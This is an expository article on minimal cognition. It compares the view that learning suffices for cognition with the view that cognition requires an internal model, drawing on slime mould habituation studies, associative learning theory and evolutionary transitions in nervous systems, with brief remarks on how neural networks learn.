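# Learning or an internal model: two criteria for minimal cognition, applied to artificial agents

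## Minimal cognition and the two proposed criteria

Minimal cognition is the least that a system must have or do to count as cognitive. Philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists use the term when they ask whether a bacterium, a plant or a simple robot has cognition, and what it lacks if it does not. One of the many proposed answers ties cognition to learning, and another ties it to an internal model of the world. People and dogs meet both criteria, but simpler creatures can meet one without the other.

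The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with many nuclei and no nerve cells, and it creeps about in search of food. If the way to food leads across a bitter but harmless substance, the slime mould at first holds back, but after enough encounters it crosses normally. Its past has changed its behaviour in a useful way, so it seems to have learned something. Nothing in the behaviour suggests that it weighs crossing against staying put before it moves. It therefore counts as minimally cognitive if learning is enough, but not if thinking ahead is required, even when both sides agree on every observation.

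Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, points out that scientists now use the word "cognition" in two ways. In the older, narrower sense, it means something like rational thought, as opposed to perception and emotion. The newer sense covers everything that cognitive science studies, including perception, emotion and the control of movement. The debate about whether organisms such as slime moulds are cognitive uses this wider sense, so a creature can qualify without doing anything that resembles human reasoning. It also doesn't have to be intelligent, because intelligence is a matter of how well a system solves problems, and a cognitive system can be very bad at solving them.

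Consciousness is a separate question from cognition. In *The origin of consciousness*, the biologists Ginsburg and Jablonka illustrate this with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games. They credit it with a superhuman ability to learn but judge it to be about as conscious as a washing machine.

### Learning and internal models

A system learns when experience changes something inside it that affects its behaviour for some time afterwards. Biologists don't count changes in behaviour caused by tiredness, injury or growth as learning. They also exclude evolution, because it can change a population without changing any individual member during its lifetime.

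Habituation is the simplest kind of learning. It is a lasting drop in response to a repeated stimulus, caused by neither fatigue nor sensory adaptation (the temporary dulling of a sense organ). Experimenters can check for both by introducing a second, different stimulus. If the animal responds to the new stimulus at full strength, its muscles are not exhausted. If its response to the original stimulus then returns, the sense organ was working all along. In sensitisation, by contrast, the system responds more vigorously after a strong or painful stimulus, often to other stimuli too. For example, a person who has just had a fright jumps at the next small noise.

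Associative learning is a change in behaviour that depends on one event having predicted another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to salivate at a signal that had regularly preceded food. To show that the pairing caused the change, an experimenter gives other animals just as many signals and just as much food, but at unrelated times, and checks that the effect doesn't appear. The predictor can also be the animal's own action, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Habituation and sensitisation don't require one event to predict another. In *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern relay a hypothesis from two biologists, Smith-Ferguson and Beekman, that the slime mould depends on these non-associative forms of learning and may have other mechanisms that make anything more complex unnecessary.

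Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, distinguish a system's states from its parameters. States change from moment to moment with incoming signals, and updating them is perception. Parameters govern how the system handles those signals. They hold steady in the short run, and revising them over longer periods is learning. A system can therefore change internally without learning, as a thermometer does when its mercury rises and falls. Corcoran and colleagues add that learning in this sense need not be conscious and can be artificial.

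An internal model is an inner structure whose states and changes correspond to those of something else and which the system uses to guide what it does. The rings in a tree trunk correspond to past growing seasons, but the tree does not use them to guide what it does, so they are a record rather than a model. A biological clock meets both conditions because its chemical cycle follows day and night, and the organism uses the cycle to prepare for dusk before the light fades.

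The clock still does not allow what philosophers call counterfactual inference. This means working out what would happen if actions or conditions were different, and choosing accordingly. A chess player makes such an inference when they see that a move would lose the queen and therefore play another.

### The criteria as conditionals

With these terms in hand, the rival accounts are short.

- **Learning criterion:** a system is cognitive if and only if it can learn.
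- **Model criterion, weak version:** a system is cognitive only if it has an internal model and uses it.
- **Model criterion, strong version:** a system is cognitive only if it has an internal model and uses it for counterfactual inference.

Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) adopt the learning criterion in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, where they define a cognitive system as one that can learn. Corcoran and colleagues defend the strong version of the model criterion, which requires an organism to be able to detach itself from the present and consider possibilities that are not actual. Flexible behaviour alone is not enough to meet this criterion.

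The "if and only if" in the learning criterion makes learning both necessary and sufficient for cognition, meaning that every cognitive system can learn and every system that can learn is cognitive. A critic could therefore challenge it with either a learner that is plainly not cognitive or a plainly cognitive system that cannot learn. Under the model criterion, having a model is only necessary, so a machine that predicts the tides from an excellent model, but that nobody would call cognitive, is not a counterexample. Corcoran and colleagues do seem to want a sufficient condition as well, since they offer counterfactual inference as the line between cognition and other kinds of adaptive flexibility. But the claim of necessity is already enough to create a disagreement with the learning account.

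The conflict between the two criteria depends on whether some systems can learn without having and using a model. If every system that can learn also had and used a model, anyone who accepted the learning criterion would have to accept the weak model criterion too. The slime mould appears to be a learner without a model under the strong version of the model criterion. Under the weak version it is harder to say, because past exposure leaves a trace in the cell that corresponds to something and affects what the cell does. Whether that trace counts as a model depends on how much correspondence the definition requires.

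Brancazio and colleagues describe several other candidates for the threshold, from the view that all self-maintaining life is cognitive to the view that cognition needs a nervous system's capacity to reorganise behaviour. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken propose a threshold between these, the coordination of sensing and movement. They see minimal cognition in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when it swims along a chemical gradient towards better conditions, but only metabolism when it switches to digesting lactose because glucose has run out.

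A criterion, which states what cognition is, also differs from a marker, which is only evidence that cognition is present. A rash is a marker of measles, but measles consists in infection with the virus, and a patient can have either the rash or the infection without the other. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) propose that one open-ended form of associative learning is a marker of the evolutionary transition from non-conscious to conscious life. They do not claim that consciousness consists in such learning. Someone could treat learning as a marker of cognition too, and odd cases would then be less of a problem. But a marker is reliable only under certain background conditions, and what reliably accompanies cognition in animals with a shared evolutionary history may not accompany it in a machine.

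### Whether cognition has a definition

Researchers want a definition of cognition partly because people now apply the word more widely. In *The cognitive agent*, Vakarelov observes that cognitive science long managed with a vague concept built around typical cases, but that this concept fails for insects and single cells. He argues that without a firmer concept, supporters of bacterial cognition risk making the notion trivial and opponents risk mere prejudice. He expects cognition to come in degrees, with no precise boundary. Other philosophers have hoped for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

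Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can supply such a mark at present. He identifies three purposes people want it to serve: sorting all systems into cognitive and non-cognitive, showing which research traditions deserve pursuit, and deciding which disciplines belong to cognitive science and should share its resources. He then considers two things a mark might capture.

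One is the everyday notion of cognition, though Facchin doubts that there is a single such notion. In a survey he cites, 44 per cent of Swiss respondents considered robots genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent did not. The leading psychological theories of concepts also count against the project, because they describe ordinary concepts as collections of typical features or remembered examples, with no feature that every instance must have. Even a perfect account of what people ordinarily mean would not tell scientists much. For example, psychologists now distinguish several kinds of memory, which they could not have discovered from the everyday meaning of the word.

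The other is a scientific kind, a category that supports generalisations, as "energy" does in physics. But cognitive science has split into traditions whose implicit definitions of cognition contradict each other, since only some of them require inner representations. Joining the definitions with an "or" would not settle any of their disputes. Researchers cannot easily use evidence to choose between the definitions, because the traditions disagree about which findings bear on cognition, as the slime mould shows. Argument has not worked well either, and even Chomsky's famous attack on behaviourism did not end it. One could wait for the traditions to converge, but Facchin sees no strong reason to expect that, and someone content to wait has little motive to look for a mark now.

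One of Facchin's examples involves the strong model criterion. Corcoran and colleagues work within active inference, a mathematical theory on which organisms act to keep their sensations close to what they expect. Kiverstein and Sims use the same theory and conclude that cognition is a form of anticipation found in all or almost all living things. If researchers who share a framework can reach opposite conclusions about bacteria, agreeing on a framework would not be enough to settle the definition.

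Akagi starts from the same disagreement but asks for a different kind of account. A characterisation of cognition could serve four purposes: ruling on which research programmes are legitimate, making explicit what scientists have learned about their subject, explaining the field to outsiders, and giving philosophers a dependable concept to argue from. Most proposals aim at the first and take sides in the disagreement. Akagi recommends an account that records where experts agree and disagree, and marks contested cases as such. Such an account would be honest and would suit a textbook, but it would list the slime mould as disputed without describing what it can do.

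Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, agrees with Akagi and adds an objection to both Corcoran and colleagues and their critics. Each side accepts that the capacity the other calls cognition exists. Researchers can study how counterfactual reasoning arose from simpler forms of life without deciding whether to call it cognition, and the label adds nothing to the explanation. Withholding the label from bacteria doesn't belittle them either, since a theorist can do so and still be astonished by what they can do.

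Brancazio and colleagues trace the popularity of the word "minimal" to Randall Beer, who simulated very simple robots in the 1990s and wanted a name for the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science. He was not mainly trying to fix a threshold. Later writers applied the term to living organisms. Lyon (2020), in *Of what is “minimal cognition” the half-baked version?*, objects that this use implies the organism has less than the full function, when nobody has specified what the full function is. She finds that biologists seldom describe other functions this way unless they mean one that is impaired or still evolving. In her view, cognition, like respiration, is necessary for staying alive, so bacteria and blue whales both have it.

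Half of this complaint is easy to answer. If "minimal" describes the requirement rather than the cognition, a system that only just meets the requirement is still cognitive, just as a bare majority is still a majority. The other half of the complaint stands, because a minimum requirement has to be a requirement for something specific. The two criteria at least define that something, and those definitions can be wrong.

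A criterion can be useful before anyone has a final definition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, draw a comparison with developmental biology, where researchers in the 1950s also felt a pressing need to define their subject. The worry receded as experiments accumulated, although biologists never agreed on a definition. Facchin also allows looser accounts with other aims, provided that nobody confuses them with the mark he rejects. If Gough is right that both capacities are real whatever they are called, researchers can test a plant, a bee or a program for each and compare the results. They would still need a further argument to conclude that something that meets the learning criterion is cognitive. They may also disagree about the tests, since Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report that some critics see no conclusive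 evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons resembles what psychologists study under that name.

### How a neural network changes

For most current machine-learning systems, the comparison depends on what changes and when. An artificial neural network is a calculation carried out in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula measures the error, for instance how little probability a language model gave to the word that came next. The training program then computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the weights hold what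 the network has retained from its examples. Once the network is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, while the input and the temporary values computed from it vary. A language model can still get better at a task within one session after receiving a few examples in its input text, which researchers call in-context learning. This does not change the weights, and the improvement is gone in a new session without those examples.

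## The learning account and its evolutionary stages

Whether either of these changes in a network counts as learning depends on how strict the learning criterion is. Ginsburg and Jablonka's definition requires very little and mentions neither neurons nor any particular kind of learning. They distinguish kinds of learning only to classify systems that already meet the definition.

In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) use "learning" in a literal sense that includes encoding, storage and recall. For example, to learn that a tone comes just before a shock, a rat has to register the pairing (encoding), keep some trace of it overnight (storage) and freeze at the tone the next morning (recall).

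They also say that learning goes beyond plasticity and priming. Plasticity covers any adjustment to circumstances, such as skin that thickens where a tool rubs. In priming, an earlier exposure makes a later response faster or stronger. The three conditions do not obviously exclude priming, because a primed organism has also registered something, kept it and then responded differently. Excluding it would require saying more about recall, perhaps that the system must retrieve something specific to the earlier event. Whether priming is excluded matters much more for plants and single cells than for rats.

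Ginsburg and Jablonka choose learning largely because it gives experimenters and theorists one framework for the whole living world and shows where kinds of cognition are continuous and where they are not. For example, an experimenter can pair a signal with food for a snail or a pigeon and compare the results. This is a good reason to organise research around learning, but a weaker reason to think that cognition consists in learning, since a convenient way of comparing animals could still leave out something cognitive that they do without learning.

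### From nerve nets to symbols

Ginsburg and Jablonka recognise five major transitions, each a qualitative change in how animals integrate, store and use the information their nervous systems process. They expect grey areas around each transition.

The earliest transition is from animals that learn without neurons to the first animals that learn with them, so on this account cognition is older than the neuron. Cnidarians (jellyfish, corals, sea anemones and hydra) give some idea of what early nervous systems could do. Their nerve cells form a diffuse net with no central brain. Researchers have documented habituation and sensitisation in hydra, jellyfish and sea anemones (Barron, Halina and Klein, *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, 2023).

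Next comes limited associative learning, in which an animal links single, simple cues or actions to what follows them. Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that this requires a centralised nervous system and a brain with some division into parts. However, Barron and colleagues also cite reports of associative learning in sea anemones. If those reports are correct, either this stage does not require a brain or "centralised" must include very slight centralisation. The second reading has some support. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, points out that most cnidarians have a ring of nerve tissue around the mouth that coordinates feeding, so their nervous systems are not wholly diffuse.

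The third transition brings unlimited associative learning. An animal at this stage can learn about new combinations of features, build chains of associations, connect events separated in time and quickly revise what it values. Ginsburg and Jablonka say this requires a hierarchically organised brain with networks dedicated to memory and value.

Imaginative animals come next, and they can plan and learn by selecting among virtual events. Such an animal might imagine two routes to a food store, notice that one ends at a river and take the other, without having walked either that day. This is close to counterfactual inference, which Corcoran and colleagues require of anything cognitive. The learning criterion and the strong model criterion can therefore be placed in the same evolutionary sequence. Ginsburg and Jablonka put the threshold of cognition before the first animal with a neuron, while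 Corcoran and colleagues put it roughly where imagination begins.

The last transition is to symbol-based human cognition and cultural learning. A child can learn that a mushroom is poisonous by being told, without tasting it or watching anyone fall ill.

Birch and colleagues roughly date the beginnings of limited associative learning to the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, among animals with very simple brains. Unlimited associative learning seems to have first appeared in the Cambrian. On present evidence, it arose three times, in the lineages of vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, though perhaps not every time in the Cambrian. Bees and rats therefore reached this stage independently rather than inheriting it from a common ancestor.

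### How an association grows

A precise description of limited learning makes it easier to see how unlimited learning differs. Such descriptions usually start with a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Under this rule, an animal learns only when the outcome differs from what it expected.

Each cue has an associative strength, V, which measures how strongly the cue leads the animal to expect the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

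ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

The term λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so it is the animal's total prediction. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error. α reflects how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, and their product sets the share of the error that the animal corrects in one trial.

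Suppose that food follows a tone, that λ is 1 and that αβ is 0.5. The tone starts with no strength at all.

| Trial | Prediction | Error | Change | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

Each gain is half the one before, which gives the familiar learning curve, steep at first and then levelling off. If the experimenter now withholds the food, the error is −0.9375 and the tone's value drops to about 0.47.

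The rule also explains a less obvious finding, which psychologists call blocking. Suppose the experimenter adds a light on the fifth trial, so that tone and light come on together before the food. The tone already predicts the food almost perfectly, so the error is only 0.0625 and the light gains about 0.03. It would have gained 0.5 if presented alone. Pairing a cue with food is therefore not enough for learning, because the cue must also predict something the animal did not already expect.

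### Why adding is not enough

In a different problem, a tone alone or a light alone brings food, but the two together bring nothing. An animal has solved the problem when it responds to either cue by itself and holds back when both appear.

A learner that only adds up strengths cannot do this. Call the cues A and B, and let the learner respond whenever the total reaches a threshold θ. The threshold must be above zero, since otherwise the learner would respond when neither cue was present. Success then requires three things at once:

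- V_A ≥ θ
- V_B ≥ θ
- V_A + V_B < θ

If each cue reaches the threshold alone, their sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ. The third requirement therefore contradicts the other two, and more training cannot help. Adding a constant background tendency to respond does not help either, as long as that tendency alone stays below the threshold.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule fails on this task. With equal numbers of the three kinds of trial and small learning steps, each cue settles at a strength of about one third. These strengths add up to about two thirds for the pair, so the learner responds most strongly to the one combination that never brings food.

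The remedy is an extra internal unit that becomes active only when A and B occur together. If each cue has a strength of 1 and the unit for the pair has a strength of −2, each cue alone gives 1 and the pair gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can find these values once the unit exists. The learner therefore needed a way to register the combination as something different from its parts, rather than a better way to adjust strengths. This fits the view of Birch and colleagues that discriminating new compound stimuli is a perceptual ability.

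A brain could have a few such units from birth, for combinations that mattered to the animal's ancestors, but it could hardly have one for every combination. Twenty features allow 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so an animal that can learn about any of them has to form its units as it learns. This is a good reason to distinguish limited from unlimited learning. It also suggests why unlimited learning might need several levels of processing, with some parts of the brain combining what others have detected.

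Solving one compound problem does not prove unlimited learning. Barron and colleagues cite evidence of blocking and "patterning" in worms, animals that Birch and colleagues tentatively place below the unlimited stage. Patterning can mean either of two tasks. If the pair brings food and the single cues do not, an additive learner with a threshold can succeed, because two cues of strength 0.6 pass a threshold of 1 only together. Such a learner fails only the reverse task, in which the single cues bring food and the pair does not. Even a worm that mastered the reverse task might do so with a fixed unit for that pair, which a simple layered network can contain.

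### Tests for unlimited associative learning

Birch and colleagues (2020) list five features that distinguish unlimited associative learning from simpler forms. Each feature suggests an experiment. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a useful comparison because it stores only one number for each cue.

| Feature | What an experimenter can do | What the basic rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Compound cues | Reward a combination differently from its parts | Fails when single cues bring food and the pair does not |
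| Novel cues | Use a cue that triggers no reflex and has no history of reward | Succeeds if the system already registers the cue |
| Second-order conditioning | Pair a tone with food, then a light with the tone but no food | The light's strength falls below zero |
| Trace conditioning | End the cue before the food arrives | No cue is present to be strengthened |
| Revisable value | Teach that a cue leads to a food, then make that food unpleasant and present the cue again | The cue keeps its old strength until further trials |

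In second-order conditioning, the tone leads the learner to expect food, and when no food comes, the rule lowers the value of both the light and the tone as predictors of food. Real animals often learn the opposite about the light and begin to respond to it. A designer could patch the rule for this case and for some of the others, so passing any one test is weak evidence of a general ability.

Birch and colleagues argue for treating the five features as a group. Animals in the wild rarely see a whole pattern at once, so they have to complete it from a part, and linking something else to that part is already a form of second-order conditioning. To tell two patterns apart, an animal must keep one in memory while it examines the other, and it needs the same kind of memory to connect a cue with something that happens later. A good feeding place can acquire a predator overnight, so these abilities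 are of little use unless the animal can also revise the values it has learned. Birch and colleagues claim only that the five features depend on one another under realistic conditions, not that they imply one another logically.

If that claim is true, the five abilities should tend to develop together in a young animal and occur together across species. An injury that damages one should also affect the others to some extent. For instance, damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair second-order conditioning and the discrimination of new compound cues.

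The evidence that any species has the whole set is indirect. Experimenters have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate studies. As far as Birch and colleagues knew, nobody had tested second-order trace conditioning with compound cues in one experiment. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new compound images and form second-order associations between smells. Trace conditioning is harder to establish in them, because some of the odour may linger when the reward arrives. Birch and colleagues therefore conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and the octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have unlimited associative learning. They suspect that sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes do not, but add that few researchers have looked closely.

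They propose the five features as a marker of consciousness. They list eight capacities, including selective attention, a system for evaluating things and a way of distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world, and think most consciousness researchers would accept that a living animal with all eight is conscious. They argue that unlimited associative learning, as evolution first produced it, needs all eight. An animal that passes the tests is probably conscious, but one that fails them might be too.

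None of this affects the threshold for cognition. A sea slug that learns only simple associations clearly meets the learning criterion, and so does a single cell that only habituates. The 2021 definition counts such simple learners as cognitive, but a reader who hears that Ginsburg and Jablonka tie mind to "unlimited associative learning" could easily suppose otherwise. In the same paper, Ginsburg and Jablonka add to the risk of confusion by saying that the transition to unlimited learning "constitutes sentience", which sounds stronger than calling it a marker.

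The learning criterion and the weak model criterion may also agree about animals capable of unlimited learning. Birch and colleagues sketch a minimal architecture for such learning, in which a central association unit exchanges signals with units for sensing, movement, memory and evaluation. They call representation a key part of this design and stress map-like representations, whose structure matches that of the body or the world. They also find it plausible that the central unit models the animal and its surroundings and sends out predictions. If so, an animal at this stage also has an internal model in the weak sense, and the two criteria can disagree only about simpler learners.

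### Ranking architectures by what they make evolvable

Barron and colleagues reject dividing cognitive evolution by capacities such as kinds of learning. They argue that if a new capacity helped the first animals that had it, natural selection explains its spread in the usual way, and there is no need to speak of a major transition. If it helped only their distant descendants, its origin is unexplained, because selection cannot favour something for its future benefits.

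They propose to look at computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, representations and memory available to a nervous system and how information moves through it. A change in architecture is a major transition if it alters evolvability, the range of new traits that descendants are likely to evolve. The first animals with the new architecture need not gain any new ability from it.

Barron and colleagues describe five such architectures in animals. A hydra has a decentralised nerve net, in which nearby cells control local movements. A flatworm has a centralised system, in which signals run mostly one way from the senses through a brain to the muscles. Insect brains are recurrent, meaning that later processing feeds back into earlier stages. Vertebrates and cephalopods have a laminated architecture, in which several recurrent systems work on the same information in parallel. Humans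 have a reflective architecture, meaning that they can also represent and change the flow of control itself.

These differences help explain some of the learning that Birch and colleagues test for. In a recurrent brain, activity can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the animal a short-term memory for connecting a cue to a later event. Recurrence also lets the animal anticipate the results of its actions, an elementary form of forward modelling. Laminated brains can do this in more detail and over several timescales.

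Barron and colleagues think that savings in energy and material drove most of these changes. If ten organs all connect directly to one another, the body needs 45 connections, and an eleventh organ adds ten more. If they all connect to a central hub instead, the body needs ten, and an eleventh organ adds one. A hub could therefore evolve because it saved energy and material, and only later make complicated limbs or new senses possible. Brains do not fossilise well enough to show what happened, so Barron and colleagues are openly speculating and aim only to show how the changes could have happened.

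The dilemma does less damage to the learning ladder than it first seems to. A defender of the ladder can answer it as Barron and colleagues do, by separating the reason a change spread from the importance of its later effects. Limited associative learning could have spread because it helped animals find food in the short term, and it could still have changed what their descendants were able to evolve. Barron and colleagues support part of this argument when they note that a population whose members can learn to cope with a new environment keeps more of its genetic variety than one that adapts by losing the members that cannot cope, and that this variety is raw material for later evolution.

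Their comparison of brains is a bigger problem for the ranking by learning. Bees and rats probably share the stage of unlimited associative learning, although bee brains have a recurrent architecture and rat brains a laminated one. Two lineages with the same abilities today can also have very different prospects for evolving new ones. The ranking misses this difference because it covers only what animals do now. It is therefore a poor guide to the evolution of nervous systems, though it may still sort learners correctly.

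It also gives a misleading impression of progress. Barron and colleagues call their own transitions "cumulative but not progressive", since each depends on earlier ones without improving on them. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complicated nervous system. Learning also has drawbacks, as Birch and colleagues recognise. An animal that completes patterns from fragments will often flee from a harmless vibration because it resembles a predator's, and frequent alarm is bad for its health. They suggest that active forgetting evolved partly to limit these false alarms.

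Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, argues that the two schemes complement each other, describing the same history at different levels of abstraction, and that their lists roughly line up. Barron and colleagues emphasise economy of resources, while Ginsburg and Jablonka give more attention to how development and learning within a lifetime can steer evolution. The lists match fairly well at the ends, where nerve nets come first and human symbol use last. They match less well in the middle, as the bee and the rat show, and Barron and colleagues deny any easy mapping between them. But Saberi is right that someone can accept both schemes, because one classifies abilities and the other classifies the machinery that makes them possible.

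There may also be few sharp steps to classify. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, attribute varied and advanced abilities to gradual adjustments in mechanisms of learning and chunking, the grouping of several items into one unit. If they are right, the change from limited to unlimited learning may be gradual. The compound-cue proof would still hold, but an animal could overcome the limit it describes for a few combinations, then for more, without any moment at which its learning became unlimited.

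### Coordination before learning

Nejad Kourki starts further back, with how a body made of many cells came to act as one. The central notion is coordination, a living system's capacity to regulate its own behaviour and that of its parts in response to internal and external signals. Nejad Kourki traces how coordination became more elaborate in early animals, using it as a stand-in for cognition rather than defining cognition in advance.

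The simplest form is collective coordination, in which no cells specialise in the task. A sponge has no neurons, but it can contract its whole body in a slow "sneeze" as cells pass chemical signals to their neighbours. Colonies of choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, change shape together, which alters the flow of water from which they filter bacteria. Signals that pass from cell to cell travel slowly and weaken over distance, so this arrangement works poorly in a large body that has to move fast.

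In specialised coordination, certain cells take over the coordinating. Neurons carry signals quickly to particular targets, while hormone-producing cells have slower, longer-lasting effects. Integrated coordination begins when such cells form larger structures, including ganglia, nerve cords, glands and brains. Nejad Kourki matches these two stages to the decentralised and centralised architectures of Barron and colleagues, and calls the earlier emergence of collective coordination "transition zero".

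This history is compatible with defining cognition as the ability to learn, but it changes what the early evolutionary stages explain. A sponge that contracts in exactly the same way every time coordinates its body without learning. If nervous systems first evolved to make such coordination faster, better learning may have been a side effect of the first neurons rather than the reason they evolved. Nejad Kourki also holds that learning typically relies on an interaction between rapid coordination and slower changes in the body, which makes learning a later development built on more basic processes.

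This objection is serious for someone who thinks cognition is whatever came first. It is less serious for a criterion that only has to separate cognitive systems from the rest, because a capacity can be a sensible threshold even if it depends on simpler ones. Nejad Kourki also doesn't avoid definition altogether. Restricting attention to fairly rapid, reversible processes excludes growth and other slow development, which already decides some cases that a definition of cognition would have to settle.

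Several critics of unlimited associative learning make a related point about fairly complex animals. An animal chasing prey has to keep track of its own position and distinguish the effects of its movements from other events in the world, whether or not it learns anything from the chase. Irvine, for example, suggests looking for animals that represent themselves acting in space and choose their actions to reach a goal. Birch and colleagues reply that unlimited learning already requires an animal to distinguish what it causes from what it does not, and that an animal with the equipment for such learning can also use it for other things. But they concede that moment-to-moment control of action may have driven the Cambrian burst of animal evolution more than learning did.

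## Whether learning alone is enough for cognition

Catching prey may take more than learning, but the learning criterion does not deny that. It says that whatever can learn is cognitive, even if all it ever learns is to put up with a bitter taste. Ginsburg and Jablonka chose this definition largely because it helps to organise research. Someone who wants a direct argument for it could reason as follows:

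1. A system that learns lets its own past guide its behaviour.
2. Guidance by its own past is what separates a cognitive system from one that merely reacts in a fixed way.
3. Therefore, whatever learns is cognitive.

The two sides in the dispute over plant cognition disagree about whether plants have anything more than fixed reactions, but they agree that fixed reactions are not cognitive. The philosopher Fred Adams, who denies that plants and bacteria have cognition, compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when a sensor detects something in the way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue against him in *Are plants cognitive?*, but they accept that hard-wired reactions to present stimuli are of no interest to cognitive science.

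Even if every cognitive system differs from a garage door in being guided by its past, it doesn't follow that everything guided by its past is cognitive. The argument also depends on what "guide" means. If it only means "affect", the argument implies that a hinge is cognitive if it squeaks today because it got wet last winter. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, treats dependence on history as necessary for learning but not sufficient. If "guide" means more than "affect", a defender of the argument has to specify what else it means, which is hard to do for very simple organisms.

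### Slime moulds and other single cells

The best evidence of learning in slime moulds is in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, by Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016). They put each slime mould on a patch of food and joined it to a fresh patch by a bridge of agar gel 13 millimetres long. The bridge was plain for 200 slime moulds, and contained quinine for 140 and caffeine for 70. Each slime mould had to cross once a day for five days.

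On the first day, the slime moulds with plain bridges took about an hour to start crossing and another hour to reach the food. The quinine group waited two and a half hours and then took four more to cross, moving in a thin strand instead of spreading out. The caffeine group waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. By the end of training, the quinine group crossed twice as fast as at first, and the caffeine group started much sooner.

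On the sixth day, the experimenters gave some of the trained slime moulds the repellent they had not met before, and they behaved as if untrained. All the slime moulds then crossed bridges without repellent for two days. On the ninth day, the quinine group was as wary of quinine as it had been on the first, while the caffeine group had regained only part of its wariness of caffeine.

Switching repellents rules out exhaustion and a general dulling of the senses, but not a change confined to the quinine receptors, because the experimenters did not test whether the new repellent had restored the response to the old one. Boisseau and colleagues suspect that the change happens at the sensors rather than anywhere more central. But ordinary sensory adaptation would probably wear off in the day between crossings, so something more lasting must have changed.

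Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, looked for the physical basis of the change. One candidate is the repellent itself. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, which confirmed the quinine result after four days of training, cites evidence that the cell absorbs the substance and keeps some of it. Every memory is stored in something, so a store of quinine that makes the cell tolerate quinine might be as good a record as a changed nerve connection, even if a sceptic could say that the slime mould contains quinine without having learned anything about it. The same study suggests that the shape of the cell's network of tubes may also matter. Early in training, most of the cells formed a branching tree, which turned into a mesh over the following days. If the absorbed chemical alone caused the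 habituation, cutting up the network should not affect how habituated the cell is.

The slime mould also raises the question of whether learning must come from a system's own experience. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes a follow-up in which untrained slime moulds fused with trained ones and acquired their tolerance. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of this research, describes the untrained partner as a clone of the trained cell. The untrained cell gained a useful habit without any of the experience that produced it. If learning requires a system's own past, that cell did not learn, although an observer who had missed the fusion could not have distinguished it from one that had.

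Very little machinery may be needed for such behaviour. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, divide a simulated slime mould into a front and a rear, each with its own fluid pressure. The tip advances at the speed

dℓ/dt = γ(p_r − p_f),

where ℓ is the position of the tip, p_r and p_f are the pressures at the rear and the front, and γ is a constant. The rear pushes the tip forward and the front pushes back. A chemical that controls the pressure forms and breaks down at both ends and diffuses between them. The repellent alters these reactions only at the front, so its effect reaches the rear slowly. Each simulated day begins with whatever pressures the previous day left behind. After Nishi and colleagues fitted the constants to the 2016 data, the model reproduced the faster crossings, the recovery and the normal speed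 on plain bridges, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours.

The equations and their constants are the same on every day of the simulation, and only the two pressures differ. By Corcoran and colleagues' distinction, the model's states have changed but its parameters have not, so it has learned nothing. One could reply that a pressure that takes days to settle is in practice a parameter. The distinction is clear only when one set of quantities changes much more slowly than the other. The model doesn't prove that real slime moulds work this way, and it deals with only two of the ten hallmarks of habituation that biologists recognise, but it does show that those two are easy to produce.

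Other single cells also habituate. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, contracts when touched, but contracts less after many touches. Claims that single cells can form associations are less secure. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* cites experiments that used electric shocks to train *Paramecium*, a swimming cell, to tell dark from light. The result would show an association only if shocks given at times unrelated to the lighting did not have the same effect. The same paper mentions that *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium*, swims in circles inside a tiny droplet and keeps circling after its release. The cell need not have connected one event with another to show this after-effect of confinement.

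An older experiment shows how such results can mislead. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, which eat bacteria. Later the cells gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have drawn them there, in which case the cells were responding to a trace of the earlier feeding in the dish rather than to a memory of their own.

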